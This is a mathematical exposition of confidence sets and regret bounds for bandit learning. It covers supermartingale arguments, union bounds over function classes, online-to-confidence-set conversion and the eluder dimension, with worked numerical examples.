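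Round $t$ multiplies this quantity by $\exp(2\lambda D_t \eta_t - 2\lambda^2\sigma^2 D_t^2)$. The noise $\eta_t$ cannot affect $D_t$ because $f$ does not depend on the data. The new factor therefore has an expected value of at most 1, as in the proof for linear models. This makes the quantity a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

$M_t$ starts at 1 and is never negative, so the stopping argument from that proof shows that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $t$,

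$$2\sum_{i<t} D_i\eta_i \;\le\; 2\lambda\sigma^2 \sum_{i<t} D_i^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac1\delta .$$

Russo and Van Roy set $\lambda = 1/(4\sigma^2)$, so that the noise can cancel at most half of the first sum plus a constant. The result is their Lemma 3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ at once,

$$L_t(f) \;\ge\; L_t(f^\star) + \frac12 \sum_{i<t} D_i^2 - 4\sigma^2\log\frac1\delta .$$

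For $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the constant is 18.4. If $f$ is wrong by 0.5 at every point, each observation adds $1/8$ to the middle term. With probability at least 99%, $f$ then has a larger squared error than the true function after 148 observations and at every later time.

### A union bound over a finite class

The lemma does not apply to the function of interest, the least-squares estimate $\hat f$, because the learner picks $\hat f$ after seeing the noise. The differences $D_i$ therefore depend on the $\eta_i$, and the factors of $M_t$ can have an expected value above 1. In the extreme case where the class is rich enough for $\hat f$ to pass through every observation, $D_i = \eta_i$ and the excess loss is $-\sum \eta_i^2$. This keeps falling as the learner collects data, whereas the lemma allows a function's loss to be below the true function's by at most a constant.

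A finite class has a milder version of the same problem. If each of 1,000 functions can violate its inequality with probability 1%, the expected number of violations can be as high as ten. Least squares picks the function with the lowest error, so it favours functions whose error the noise happened to lower.

The remedy is to apply the lemma to every function in $\mathcal{F}$ with failure probability $\delta/|\mathcal{F}|$. By the union bound, all the inequalities then hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, with $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$. One of them is the inequality for $\hat f$, whichever function that turns out to be. Since $f^\star$ is in the class and $\hat f$ has the smallest squared error in it, $L_t(\hat f) \le L_t(f^\star)$. The two losses therefore drop out, leaving

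$$\sum_{i<t} \left( \hat f(x_i) - f^\star(x_i) \right)^2 \;\le\; \beta, \qquad \beta = 8\sigma^2 \log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

So the confidence set with squared radius $\beta$ around $\hat f$ contains the true function in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\beta$ is about 92 for a class of 1,000 functions and about 147 for a class of a million. If the learner has tried one point 1,000 times, the estimate there is within $\sqrt{92/1000} \approx 0.30$ of the truth for the smaller class and within 0.38 for the larger one. For rewards between 0 and 1, using $\sigma^2 = 1/4$ divides $\beta$ by four and halves both margins.

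For general $\lambda$, the same steps give $\beta = \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta) / (\lambda(1 - 2\lambda\sigma^2))$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 1/(4\sigma^2)$. This minimum is no larger for a learner that chooses its points as it goes than for one that fixes them all in advance. With fixed points, the ordinary sub-Gaussian bound limits the noise term to $2\sigma\sqrt{2\sum D_i^2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}$ for every $f$. Setting $\sum D_i^2$ equal to this limit and solving gives $8\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ again.

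The learner needs to know $\sigma$ or an upper bound on it. Pacchiano (2025), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, instead assumes that rewards, noise and functions are all at most $B$ in absolute value. He proves the same kind of guarantee with $\beta = 4cB^2\log(t|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ for some constant $c$. His proof uses Freedman's inequality, which bounds a sum of noise terms using both their variance and their range. The dependence on range keeps $\beta$ large even when the variance is tiny.

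The sub-Gaussian approach has a similar weakness. A reward that equals 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.01, but its smallest valid variance proxy is about 0.107. The formula therefore gives a value of $\beta$ more than ten times larger than it would with the variance in place of $\sigma^2$.

### Infinite classes and the scale of the net

For an infinite class, Russo and Van Roy use a covering net of scale $\alpha$, whose size is the covering number $N(\mathcal{F}, \alpha)$. The distance between two functions is their largest difference at any point. A union bound over the net extends the lemma to all its members at once. The estimate $\hat f$ is usually not in the net, but some member $g$ lies within $\alpha$ of it, and the proof bounds the error from replacing $\hat f$ with $g$.

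Moving from $\hat f$ to $g$ changes each squared error by at most $2\alpha|y_i| + 2C\alpha + \alpha^2$, and each squared difference from $f^\star$ by at most $4C\alpha + \alpha^2$. The observation $y_i$ includes noise, which has no fixed upper limit. However, a second union bound shows that $|\eta_i| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\log(4i^2/\delta)}$ for all $i$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Adding up the changes and doubling, as in the finite case, gives the squared radius in their equation (8):

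$$\beta_t = 8\sigma^2 \log\frac{N(\mathcal{F},\alpha)}{\delta} \;+\; 2\alpha t \left( 8C + \sqrt{8\sigma^2 \log\frac{4t^2}{\delta}} \right).$$

The confidence sets then contain $f^\star$ in all rounds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, because the lemma and the bound on the size of the noise each fail with probability at most $\delta$.

The first term is the finite-class formula applied to the net. The second is the rounding error, and it carries a factor of $t$ because a discrepancy of up to $\alpha$ enters in every round. A finer net reduces the second term but has more members. To see the trade-off, take functions that depend on ten parameters between 0 and 1 and change by at most $\lVert w - w' \rVert$ when the parameters change from $w$ to $w'$. Russo and Van Roy bound the logarithm of the covering number of such a class by $10\log(1 + 1/\alpha)$. With $\sigma = C = 1$, $\delta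 = 0.01$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the formula gives:

| Net scale $\alpha$ | Term for the net | Term for rounding | $\beta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 406 | 412 | 818 |
| 0.001 (that is, $1/t$) | 590 | 41 | 631 |
| 0.000001 (that is, $1/t^2$) | 1,142 | 0.04 | 1,142 |

Russo and Van Roy choose $\alpha = 1/t^2$ because the rounding term then tends to zero and drops out of the formulas. This choice is convenient but not the best. Covering numbers of parametric classes grow like a power of $1/\alpha$, so the first term is roughly twice as large as it would be with $\alpha = 1/t$, which would leave a rounding term that grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$. Both choices give the same order of growth.

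The guarantee holds for a single $\alpha$ used in all rounds, but a scale of $1/t^2$ requires a new net in every round. A further union bound over rounds extends the guarantee to this case and adds a term of order $\sigma^2\log t$. If the learner knows the number of rounds $T$ in advance, it can instead fix the scale at $1/T^2$. The paper on the eluder dimension does this, but uses a coarser scale when no two functions in the class are within $1/T^2$ of each other.

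### Linear and generalised linear classes

For a linear function $w^\top\phi(x)$ with feature vectors of length at most $G$, changing $w$ to $w'$ changes every prediction by at most $G\lVert w - w'\rVert$. A net of parameter vectors at scale $\alpha/G$ therefore gives a net of functions at scale $\alpha$. If the parameter vectors are $d$-dimensional and have bounded length, this net needs on the order of $(1/\alpha)^d$ members, so $\log N(\mathcal{F},\alpha)$ is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1/t^2$, $\beta_t$ is of order $d\log(t/\delta)$.

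A generalised linear model passes the linear score through a known increasing function $g$, so the mean reward is $g(w^\top\phi(x))$. For example, a logistic curve turns an advertisement's score into the probability of a click. If the slope of $g$ is bounded, a small change in $w$ still causes only a small change in every prediction, so the functions in the covering net can be counted in the same way, and $\beta_t$ is again of order $d\log(t/\delta)$. The probability argument is the same as for the linear model, and only the covering number has to be recalculated.

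Russo and Van Roy summarise the growth of the covering number by the Kolmogorov dimension $\dim_K$, the upper limit of $\log N(\mathcal{F},\alpha)/\log(1/\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes to zero. It is at most $d$ for the $d$-parameter models above. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both set to $1/t^2$, the squared radius is about $16\sigma^2(1 + \dim_K)\log t$ for large $t$.

As with Foster and Rakhlin's net, the constant is worse than in the self-normalised inequality. For fixed $\delta$ and large $t$, the leading term is $16\sigma^2 d\log t$, compared with $\sigma^2 d\log t$ for the self-normalised inequality. The bonus scales with the square root of this term, so it is about four times larger. Even the smaller radius can be far too large in practice. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear bandit with ten features, 100 actions and Gaussian noise over 1,000 rounds. An optimistic learner using the self-normalised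 ellipsoid had an average regret of 339.7, compared with 68.9 for one using an elliptical bonus with a multiplier tuned to the problem. The tuning required knowing the number of rounds, and a learner facing a new problem would not have a tuned multiplier available.

### Confidence sets from an online predictor

A confidence set built with a union bound grows with the number of functions in the class, even if many of them agree on all the data so far. Another method replaces the number of functions with the performance of an algorithm that predicts each observation before it arrives. The idea goes back at least to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári named it online-to-confidence-set conversion in 2012. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) develops it systematically for generalised linear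 models.

They assume that $y_i$ has probability density $p(y_i \mid \phi_i, w^\star)$, where the family $p$ is known and only the parameter $w^\star$ is unknown. The loss of a parameter $w$ in round $i$ is $\ell_i(w) = -\log p(y_i \mid \phi_i, w)$. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, this loss is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Let $\hat w$ be the parameter with the smallest total loss on the data so far.

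Now imagine a predictor that sees $\phi_i$, outputs a density $p_i$ for the coming observation, and incurs the loss $-\log p_i(y_i)$ once $y_i$ arrives. Adding and subtracting its losses splits the excess loss of the true parameter into two sums:

$$\sum_i \big(\ell_i(w^\star) - \ell_i(\hat w)\big) = \sum_i \big(-\log p_i(y_i) - \ell_i(\hat w)\big) + \sum_i \log\frac{p_i(y_i)}{p(y_i \mid \phi_i, w^\star)} .$$

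The first sum is the predictor's regret against $\hat w$. It measures prediction loss, not lost reward, so it needs its own name here: prediction regret. The second sum is the logarithm of a product of likelihood ratios. The predictor must choose $p_i$ before $y_i$ arrives, so each ratio has an expected value of 1 given the past:

$$\int \frac{p_i(y)}{p(y \mid \phi_i, w^\star)}\, p(y \mid \phi_i, w^\star)\, dy = \int p_i(y)\, dy = 1 .$$

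By Ville's inequality, the second sum stays below $\log(1/\delta)$ in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The excess loss of the true parameter is therefore at most the prediction regret plus $\log(1/\delta)$, and the confidence set contains every $w$ whose excess loss is within that limit.

This handles the dependence of $\hat w$ on the data differently from the union bound. The probabilistic part of the argument involves only the predictor, which predicts each observation before seeing it. The comparison with $\hat w$ uses a bound on prediction regret that holds for every data sequence and every comparator, including one the learner picks in hindsight. The proof needs only a bound on the regret the predictor would have, so nobody has to run it. Lee, Yun and Jun (2023), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, stress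 this advantage over earlier conversions, which used the predictor's actual outputs.

The method is closely related to Lemma 3. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio between a fixed $f$ and $f^\star$ is exactly the process $M_t$ with $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. At that value of $\lambda$, the $\sum D_i^2$ terms cancel, leaving a bound on the excess loss alone. With Russo and Van Roy's smaller $\lambda$, half of $\sum D_i^2$ remains, which they need to bound a distance between functions. In a linear model fitted without a penalty, excess squared loss equals squared distance from the estimate. The union bound over a finite set of linear functions would then give $2\sigma^2$ in place of $8\sigma^2$, provided that the estimate is chosen from that same finite set and the confidence set is measured by excess loss.

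### When the conversion avoids a net

For a finite class, a suitable predictor is the average of all the models, with each model weighted by how well it has predicted so far. This is Bayesian updating from a uniform prior, also known as exponential weights. Write $\mathcal{L}(f)$ for the total log loss of $f$. The total log loss of the average is

$$-\log\Big( \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} e^{-\mathcal{L}(f)} \Big) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\hat f) + \log|\mathcal{F}| ,$$

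because the sum is at least as large as its largest term. The prediction regret is therefore at most $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, and the confidence limit is $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$, the same as from a union bound over likelihood ratios. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, point out that the set with the predictor's actual loss is never larger than the union-bound set and can be smaller. If 500 of 1,000 functions tie for the best fit, the sum contains 500 equal terms and the regret is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, compared with $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$.

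For linear and generalised linear models, Clerico and colleagues use the same predictor with a Gaussian prior of variance $\gamma^2$ on each parameter. The average over parameters becomes a Gaussian integral, or is bounded by one, so the proof needs no net. With $\hat w$ now the estimate that includes the matching penalty $\lVert w\rVert^2/(2\gamma^2)$, the limit on the excess loss is

$$\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2} + \frac12 \log\det\Big( I + \gamma^2 M \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top \Big) + \log\frac1\delta ,$$

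where $M$ is a bound on the variance of an observation at any value of the score. It is 1 for a linear model with unit noise and $1/4$ for a logistic one. In the linear case, this essentially recovers the self-normalised bound. Kirschner and colleagues find that averaging the likelihood ratio, instead of the noise alone, also removes a cross term and reduces the squared radius by up to a factor of two.

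The limit depends heavily on the choice of predictor. A predictor that outputs a single parameter in each round and incurs squared loss has, at best, a regret of order $d\log t$ times the largest squared observation. With Gaussian noise, the largest squared observation grows like $\log t$, so the limit grows like $d(\log t)^2$. Predicting with a distribution instead removes the extra logarithm. The constants in the regret bound also carry over to the limit. For logistic regression, Kirschner and colleagues insert a published regret bound of $10d\log(e + St/(2d))$, where $S$ bounds the length of $w^\star$. With ten features of length at most 1, $S = 1$, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives a limit of about 627. The Gaussian-prior formula with $\gamma = 1$ gives about 33 if $\hat w$ also has length at most 1.

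### What the conversion gains and what it assumes

The determinant depends on the features the learner has seen. If they span only $r$ of the $d$ dimensions, the logarithmic term scales with $r$, whereas a net fixed in advance covers all $d$. The limit also doesn't depend on how flat the link function $g$ becomes. Most earlier results for generalised linear models contained a factor of one over the smallest slope of $g$, and in logistic regression this factor can be exponentially large in the dimension.

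Clerico and colleagues tighten the bound further when the features do not depend on the observations, as in a designed experiment. The imagined predictor can then be defined using all the features in advance, and even $w^\star$, since it exists only in the proof. For a linear model with unit noise and a sample size fixed in advance, half the squared distance between $\hat w$ and $w^\star$ on the data is at most $d\log 3 + 2\log(1/\delta)$, which doesn't grow with the number of observations. For ten features and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 20. The formula for adaptively chosen features, with $\gamma = 1$ and vectors of length at most 1, gives about 40 at 10,000 observations and 51 at 100,000. A bandit learner cannot use the smaller bound, because its actions depend on earlier rewards. Lattimore proved a lower bound in 2023 that matches the adaptive rate for linear models, so the extra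 logarithm is needed when features are chosen adaptively.

A second kind of conversion centres the set on the predictor's outputs instead of on $\hat w$. The set's size then depends on the prediction regret against $w^\star$, which can be much smaller if $w^\star$ has special structure. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 features matter, each feature is at most 1 in size, $w^\star$ has length at most 1, and there are 10,000 observations with unit noise. With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit on half the summed squared distance is about 250, compared with about 4,600 from the formula that ignores sparsity. The learner must know how many features matter and, unlike with the first kind of conversion, must run the predictor, which averages over subsets of the features. Kirschner and colleagues describe efficient sparse prediction as an open problem.

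Like the union bound, all these results assume that the model contains the truth. They also assume more about the noise, because the likelihood ratios require a known family of densities, but this requirement can be relaxed. Clerico and colleagues need only an upper bound on the exponential moments of $y_i$, and *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) gives the argument for squared loss with noise that is sub-Gaussian given the past. Some of the results, including those for sparse parameters, also require a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, which is a strong condition for logistic regression.

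The decomposition is valid for any model, including a neural network, but neural networks lack a good bound on the prediction regret. A Bayesian average has low regret if its prior gives enough weight to functions close to $\hat f$. With a uniform prior on $d$ bounded parameters, the functions within $\alpha$ of $\hat f$ have a weight of order $\alpha^d$, which adds about $d\log(1/\alpha)$ to the regret, plus a rounding error for the distance $\alpha$. Russo and Van Roy's equation (8) has the same two terms. For a class without a convenient integral, bounding the regret of such an average therefore takes much the same work as counting the members of a net.

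## From width to regret: the eluder dimension, from 2013

The width of a valid confidence set bounds each round's regret, but validity alone does not make the width shrink, because the functions in the set, which agree closely on past points, may still disagree completely at the next one.

Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with $n$ actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0, without noise. The class $\mathcal{F}$ has $n$ functions, where function $i$ equals 1 at action $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ and the learner has tried ten actions without success. Each failure rules out only one function, so 990 remain. They all fit the data perfectly, and the width at every untried action is still 1. If the rewarding action is equally likely to be any of the $n$, a learner that never repeats a failure loses $(n-1)/2$ on average, or 499.5 here.

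Ordinary prediction is trivial for the same class. If an action is drawn at random, predicting a reward of 0 is correct with probability 99.9%, even without any data. Statistical learning theory measures the difficulty of such prediction by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points on which the functions in a class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. This class has VC dimension 1, because no function in it equals 1 at two points. Observing a reward of 1 would reveal the value of every other action, but the learner may have to try many actions before seeing one.

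The size of the class doesn't predict regret any better. Foster and Rakhlin use a version of this example to show that no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ for every class. For 1,000 functions and 1,000 rounds, that expression is only about 83.

### Dependence at a given scale

The eluder dimension rests on a notion of dependence between points. Russo and Van Roy call a point $x$ $\varepsilon$-dependent on $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if every pair of functions $f, f'$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

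$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f(x_i) - f'(x_i)\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |f(x) - f'(x)| \le \varepsilon .$$

Otherwise $x$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of the earlier points, meaning that some pair of functions nearly agrees on those points but differs by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x$.

The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every point is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the points before it. The name comes from Russo and Van Roy's example of a politician who tries to keep reporters from learning her position for as long as she can, although nothing she tells them may follow from what she has already said. For linear functions with unrestricted parameters, 0-independence is ordinary linear independence, so the length of the longest such sequence equals the dimension of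 the feature vectors.

Later authors often require one of the two functions to be the true one, $f^\star$. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, note that the resulting dimension is never larger than the original and is enough for the known applications.

### A sequence worked by hand

Take the functions $f_w(x) = wx$ with slopes $w$ between $-1$ and 1 and points $x$ between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Two slopes can differ by at most 2, and functions whose slopes differ by $v$ differ by $|v|x$ at $x$. The following five points form a sequence in which each is 0.5-independent of its predecessors:

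| Point | Largest slope difference allowed by earlier points | Resulting difference at the point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.600 |
| 0.31 | 1.67 | 0.517 |
| 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.510 |
| 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.503 |
| 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.503 |

For the third row, the squares of 0.30 and 0.31 sum to 0.186, so the slope difference can be at most $0.5/\sqrt{0.186} \approx 1.16$. After the fifth point, this limit falls to 0.40, so no two remaining functions can differ by more than 0.40 anywhere, and the sequence cannot continue.

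No other choice of points gives a longer sequence. The square of each new point must exceed the sum of the earlier squares, so each point more than doubles that sum. The sum starts above $1/16$ and exceeds 1 after five points, so no sixth point is large enough. The dimension at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is therefore 5, although the class has a single parameter. Halving $\varepsilon$ allows two more points, so the dimension grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

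The order of the points matters. If the learner starts with $x = 1$, the slope difference is at most 0.5 from then on, and every other point is dependent on the first. The eluder dimension describes the least informative order.

### How often the width can be large

Write $w_t(x)$ for the width at $x$ of the confidence set in round $t$, and suppose that its squared radius $\beta_t$ never decreases. Proposition 8 in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* states that the number of rounds $t \le T$ with $w_t(x_t) > \varepsilon$ is at most

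$$\left( \frac{4\beta_T}{\varepsilon^2} + 1 \right) \dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon).$$

The statement is deterministic and holds for every sequence of points and every set of observations, whether or not the confidence sets contain the true function.

The proof first shows that the point of a wide round cannot be $\varepsilon$-dependent on many separate groups of earlier points. If $w_t(x_t) > \varepsilon$, the confidence set contains two functions $f$ and $f'$ that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $x_t$. If $x_t$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on a group of earlier points, the squared differences between $f$ and $f'$ on that group must sum to more than $\varepsilon^2$, because otherwise the functions would differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at $x_t$. If $K$ such groups share no rounds, the squared differences over all past rounds sum to at least $K\varepsilon^2$.

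But both functions are within $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ of the least-squares estimate $\hat f$, measured by the square root of the summed squared difference. By the triangle inequality, they are within $2\sqrt{\beta_t}$ of each other. Their summed squared difference is therefore at most $4\beta_t$, and $K \le 4\beta_T/\varepsilon^2$.

The other half of the proof shows that a long list of wide rounds must contain a point that is dependent on many groups. Suppose there are $\tau$ wide rounds, and list their points in order. Write $d$ for $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ and choose the whole number $K$ for which

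$$Kd + 1 \le \tau \le (K+1)d .$$

If $K = 0$, there are at most $d$ wide rounds and the proof is finished. Otherwise, set up $K$ bins and put one of the first $K$ points in each. Then go through the remaining points in order:

- If the point is $\varepsilon$-independent of the contents of some bin, add it to that bin.
- If the point is $\varepsilon$-dependent on the contents of every bin, stop.

Within a bin, every point is $\varepsilon$-independent of the points placed before it. This includes the first point, since two functions in $\mathcal{F}$ differ there by more than $\varepsilon$. By the definition of the eluder dimension, each bin therefore holds at most $d$ points. The $K$ bins together hold at most $Kd$ points, but the list has at least $Kd + 1$, so the procedure must stop at a point that is $\varepsilon$-dependent on $K$ disjoint groups of earlier points. That point belongs to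 a wide round, so $K \le 4\beta_T/\varepsilon^2$. Substituting this bound into $\tau \le (K+1)d$ gives the proposition.

For the one-parameter class above, with $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is $17 \times 5 = 85$ wide rounds, while the true maximum is 62.

### A worked count

For the earlier class of 1,000 functions, $\beta \approx 92.1$ when $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. With ten actions, the eluder dimension is at most 10, so Proposition 8 allows up to about 14,750 wide rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of the chosen action could be uncertain by more than half the reward range in every one of those rounds.

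Most of the slack comes from $\beta$, and little from the counting argument. If the values of the ten actions could vary freely, with the same $\beta$, the width at an action tried $n$ times would be $2\sqrt{\beta/n}$. This stays above 0.5 for the first 1,474 choices of each action, or 14,740 rounds in all. Ordinary confidence intervals for ten averages, with sample sizes fixed in advance, reach a total width of 0.5 after about 240 trials each. That is 2,400 trials in all, about a sixth of the number the proposition allows. With $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, both numbers fall by a factor of about four.

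### Summing the widths

A count at one scale $\varepsilon$ is not yet a bound on regret, but the proposition holds at all scales. Russo and Van Roy sort the widths from largest to smallest, $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge w_{(T)}$. Widths of at most $1/T$ contribute no more than 1 in total. For the rest, set $d = \dim_E(\mathcal{F}, 1/T)$. If $w_{(j)} > \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon \ge 1/T$, at least $j$ rounds have a width above $\varepsilon$, so

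$$j \le \left(\frac{4\beta_T}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right) d, \qquad \text{and for } j > d, \quad \varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{4\beta_T d}{j - d}} .$$

This step can use the same $d$ for every $\varepsilon$ above $1/T$ because the phrase "for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$" in the definition ensures that the dimension never increases with $\varepsilon$.

So the $j$-th largest width is at most $\sqrt{4\beta_T d/(j-d)}$ once $j$ exceeds $d$. The $d$ largest widths have no such limit, but none can exceed $C$, the range of the functions. Adding everything up, and using the fact that $\sum_{m=1}^{T} 1/\sqrt{m} \le 2\sqrt{T}$, gives their Lemma 5:

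$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(x_t) \;\le\; 1 + dC + 4\sqrt{d\,\beta_T\,T} .$$

When the confidence sets contain $f^\star$ in every round, the regret of an optimistic learner is at most this sum, and therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\dim_E \cdot \beta \cdot T}$. The expected regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the prior, has a bound of the same order. Given the data, the action it draws has the same distribution as the best action, so the two actions have the same expected upper confidence bound, and the optimism argument holds in expectation.

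In the example with ten actions, the bound is about $11 + 121\sqrt{T}$. It falls below the trivial bound of $T$ only after about 14,760 rounds. After a million rounds, it guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.12 per round.

Using $1/T$ as the smallest scale is a convenience. Foster and Rakhlin show that $1/\sqrt{T}$ is small enough, because the widths below it add up to at most $\sqrt{T}$, which is no larger in order than the main term.

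### Overfitting and extrapolation

With the squared radius for a general class, the main term is of order

$$\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, 1/T)\;\cdot\;\log N(\mathcal{F}, \alpha)\;\cdot\;T}$$

for a sufficiently fine net scale $\alpha$, up to logarithms. The logarithm of the covering number pays for overfitting, because a larger class offers more wrong functions for the noise to favour. The eluder dimension pays for extrapolation, which means inferring the values of actions from data about other actions.

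Extrapolation and noise can each add to the sum of widths without the other. If there is no noise, the learner can set $\beta = 0$ and keep only functions that fit the data exactly. By Proposition 8, there are then at most $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ wide rounds, all due to extrapolation, as in the indicator class. If there is only one point to predict, the dimension is at most 1 and the learner has nothing to extrapolate, but the sum of widths still grows like $\sqrt{\beta T}$ because noise leaves the estimate uncertain.

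For $d$-dimensional linear models both factors are of order $d\log T$, so the general argument gives a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$, which matches the bound for LinUCB up to constants.

### The dimension of standard classes

| Class | Eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Any functions on $n$ actions | at most $n$ |
| Linear in $d$ features | order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
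| Generalised linear in $d$ features, slope ratio $r$ | order $r^2 d\log(r/\varepsilon)$ |
| Quadratic in $p$ features | order $p^2\log(p/\varepsilon)$ |
| Indicators of $n$ actions and the zero function, $\varepsilon < 1$ | $n$ |

**Finite action sets.** Suppose there are $n$ actions. Every action is $\varepsilon$-dependent on itself by definition, so none can appear twice in an independent sequence, and the sequence has length at most $n$. When the actions' values are unrelated, the dimension reaches $n$ at scales below the range of the values. The regret bound then has the familiar factor $\sqrt{n}$, although $\beta$ also grows with $n$ for such a rich class.

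**Linear functions.** For parameter vectors of length at most $S$ and feature vectors of length at most 1, Russo and Van Roy prove

$$\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon) \;\le\; 3d\,\frac{e}{e-1}\,\ln\!\left(3 + 3\Big(\frac{2S}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\right) + 1 .$$

The proof again uses the elliptical potential argument. Each independent point multiplies the determinant of a regularised Gram matrix by at least $3/2$. For the one-parameter class above, the formula gives 19.7, but the true value is 5. The order is still right, since Li and colleagues include a proof that the dimension of the linear class is at least a constant times $d\log(S/\varepsilon)$.

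For generalised linear functions, $r$ is the ratio of the link function $g$'s largest slope to its smallest over the possible scores. Where $g$ is nearly flat, very different parameters give almost the same prediction, so data from that region do little to narrow down predictions where $g$ is steep. The regret bound is of order $rd\sqrt{T}\log(rT)$, a slight improvement on the best earlier result.

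The factor $r^2$ in the dimension can be very large. For a logistic curve, it is about 1.6 when scores range from $-1$ to 1 and about 1,400 when they range from $-5$ to 5. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know whether this factor was necessary. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension* that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable and that, for logistic models with enough features, the dimension can grow exponentially with the range of scores.

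Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, bound the eluder dimension of quadratic functions $\phi(x)^\top M \phi(x)$, where $M$ is an unknown $p \times p$ matrix. The bound is of order $p^2$, as the linear result would suggest, because these functions are linear in the $p^2$ products of pairs of features. Polynomials of higher degree work the same way, with one feature for each product of the original features.

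### Indicators, thresholds and parities

Russo and Van Roy give the eluder dimension of the indicator class as $n$, but the $n$ indicators alone have dimension $n - 1$. After $n - 1$ actions, only one indicator is zero on all of them, so no other function in the class agrees with it on those actions and differs at the last one. The function that is zero everywhere does, so adding it makes the eluder dimension exactly $n$, while the VC dimension is still 1.

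The class of threshold functions on $1, \dots, n$ also has dimension $n$. Each function is 0 up to some point and 1 from there on, or 0 everywhere. If a learner tries the actions from left to right and sees only zeros, the next action could always be the first with a value of 1. Suppose only action $n$ gives a reward of 1. An optimistic learner gives all untried actions the same upper bound of 1, so if it breaks ties to the left, it tries the actions in order and fails $n-1$ times. But action $n$ is at least as good as every other action under every function in the class, so a learner that uses this fact could take it in the first round and have no regret.

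For functions that take only two values, Li and colleagues prove that every class with a large eluder dimension contains one of these two patterns. They colour each pair of points in an eluder sequence red or blue according to whether the function for the earlier point agrees with $f^\star$ at the later one. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a large group of points whose pairs all have the same colour, and this group forms a subsequence that looks like the indicators or the thresholds. If the dimension is $m$, the subsequence has at least $\log_4 m$ points, so a class of dimension 1,000 must contain one of the two patterns on at least five points.

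A class can have a low eluder dimension even when no small generalised linear model can represent it. A parity function multiplies a chosen subset of $d$ entries, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$. There are $2^d$ such functions, but Li and colleagues show that their eluder dimension is at most $d$, because parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. For $d = 20$, the class has about a million functions and an eluder dimension of at most 20. A generalised linear model with an increasing $g$ would need at least 1,023 features to represent the same class.

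### A shorter proof, and learning in episodes

The binning and sorting steps are not the only way to sum the widths. *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, a paper from October 2026, instead measures the disagreement at a point relative to the disagreement on past data. For a small constant $\rho > 0$, define

$$s_t(x) = \sup_{f, f' \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{|f(x) - f'(x)|}{\sqrt{\rho + \sum_{i<t} (f(x_i) - f'(x_i))^2}} .$$

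Two functions in the confidence set have a summed squared difference of at most $4\beta_t$, so the width at $x$ is at most $\sqrt{\rho + 4\beta_t}\; s_t(x)$. The squared eluder coefficient is the largest value that $\sum_t s_t(x_t)^2$ can take over all sequences of $T$ points. Writing $E$ for it, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(x_t) \;\le\; \sqrt{(\rho + 4\beta_T)\, E\, T} .$$

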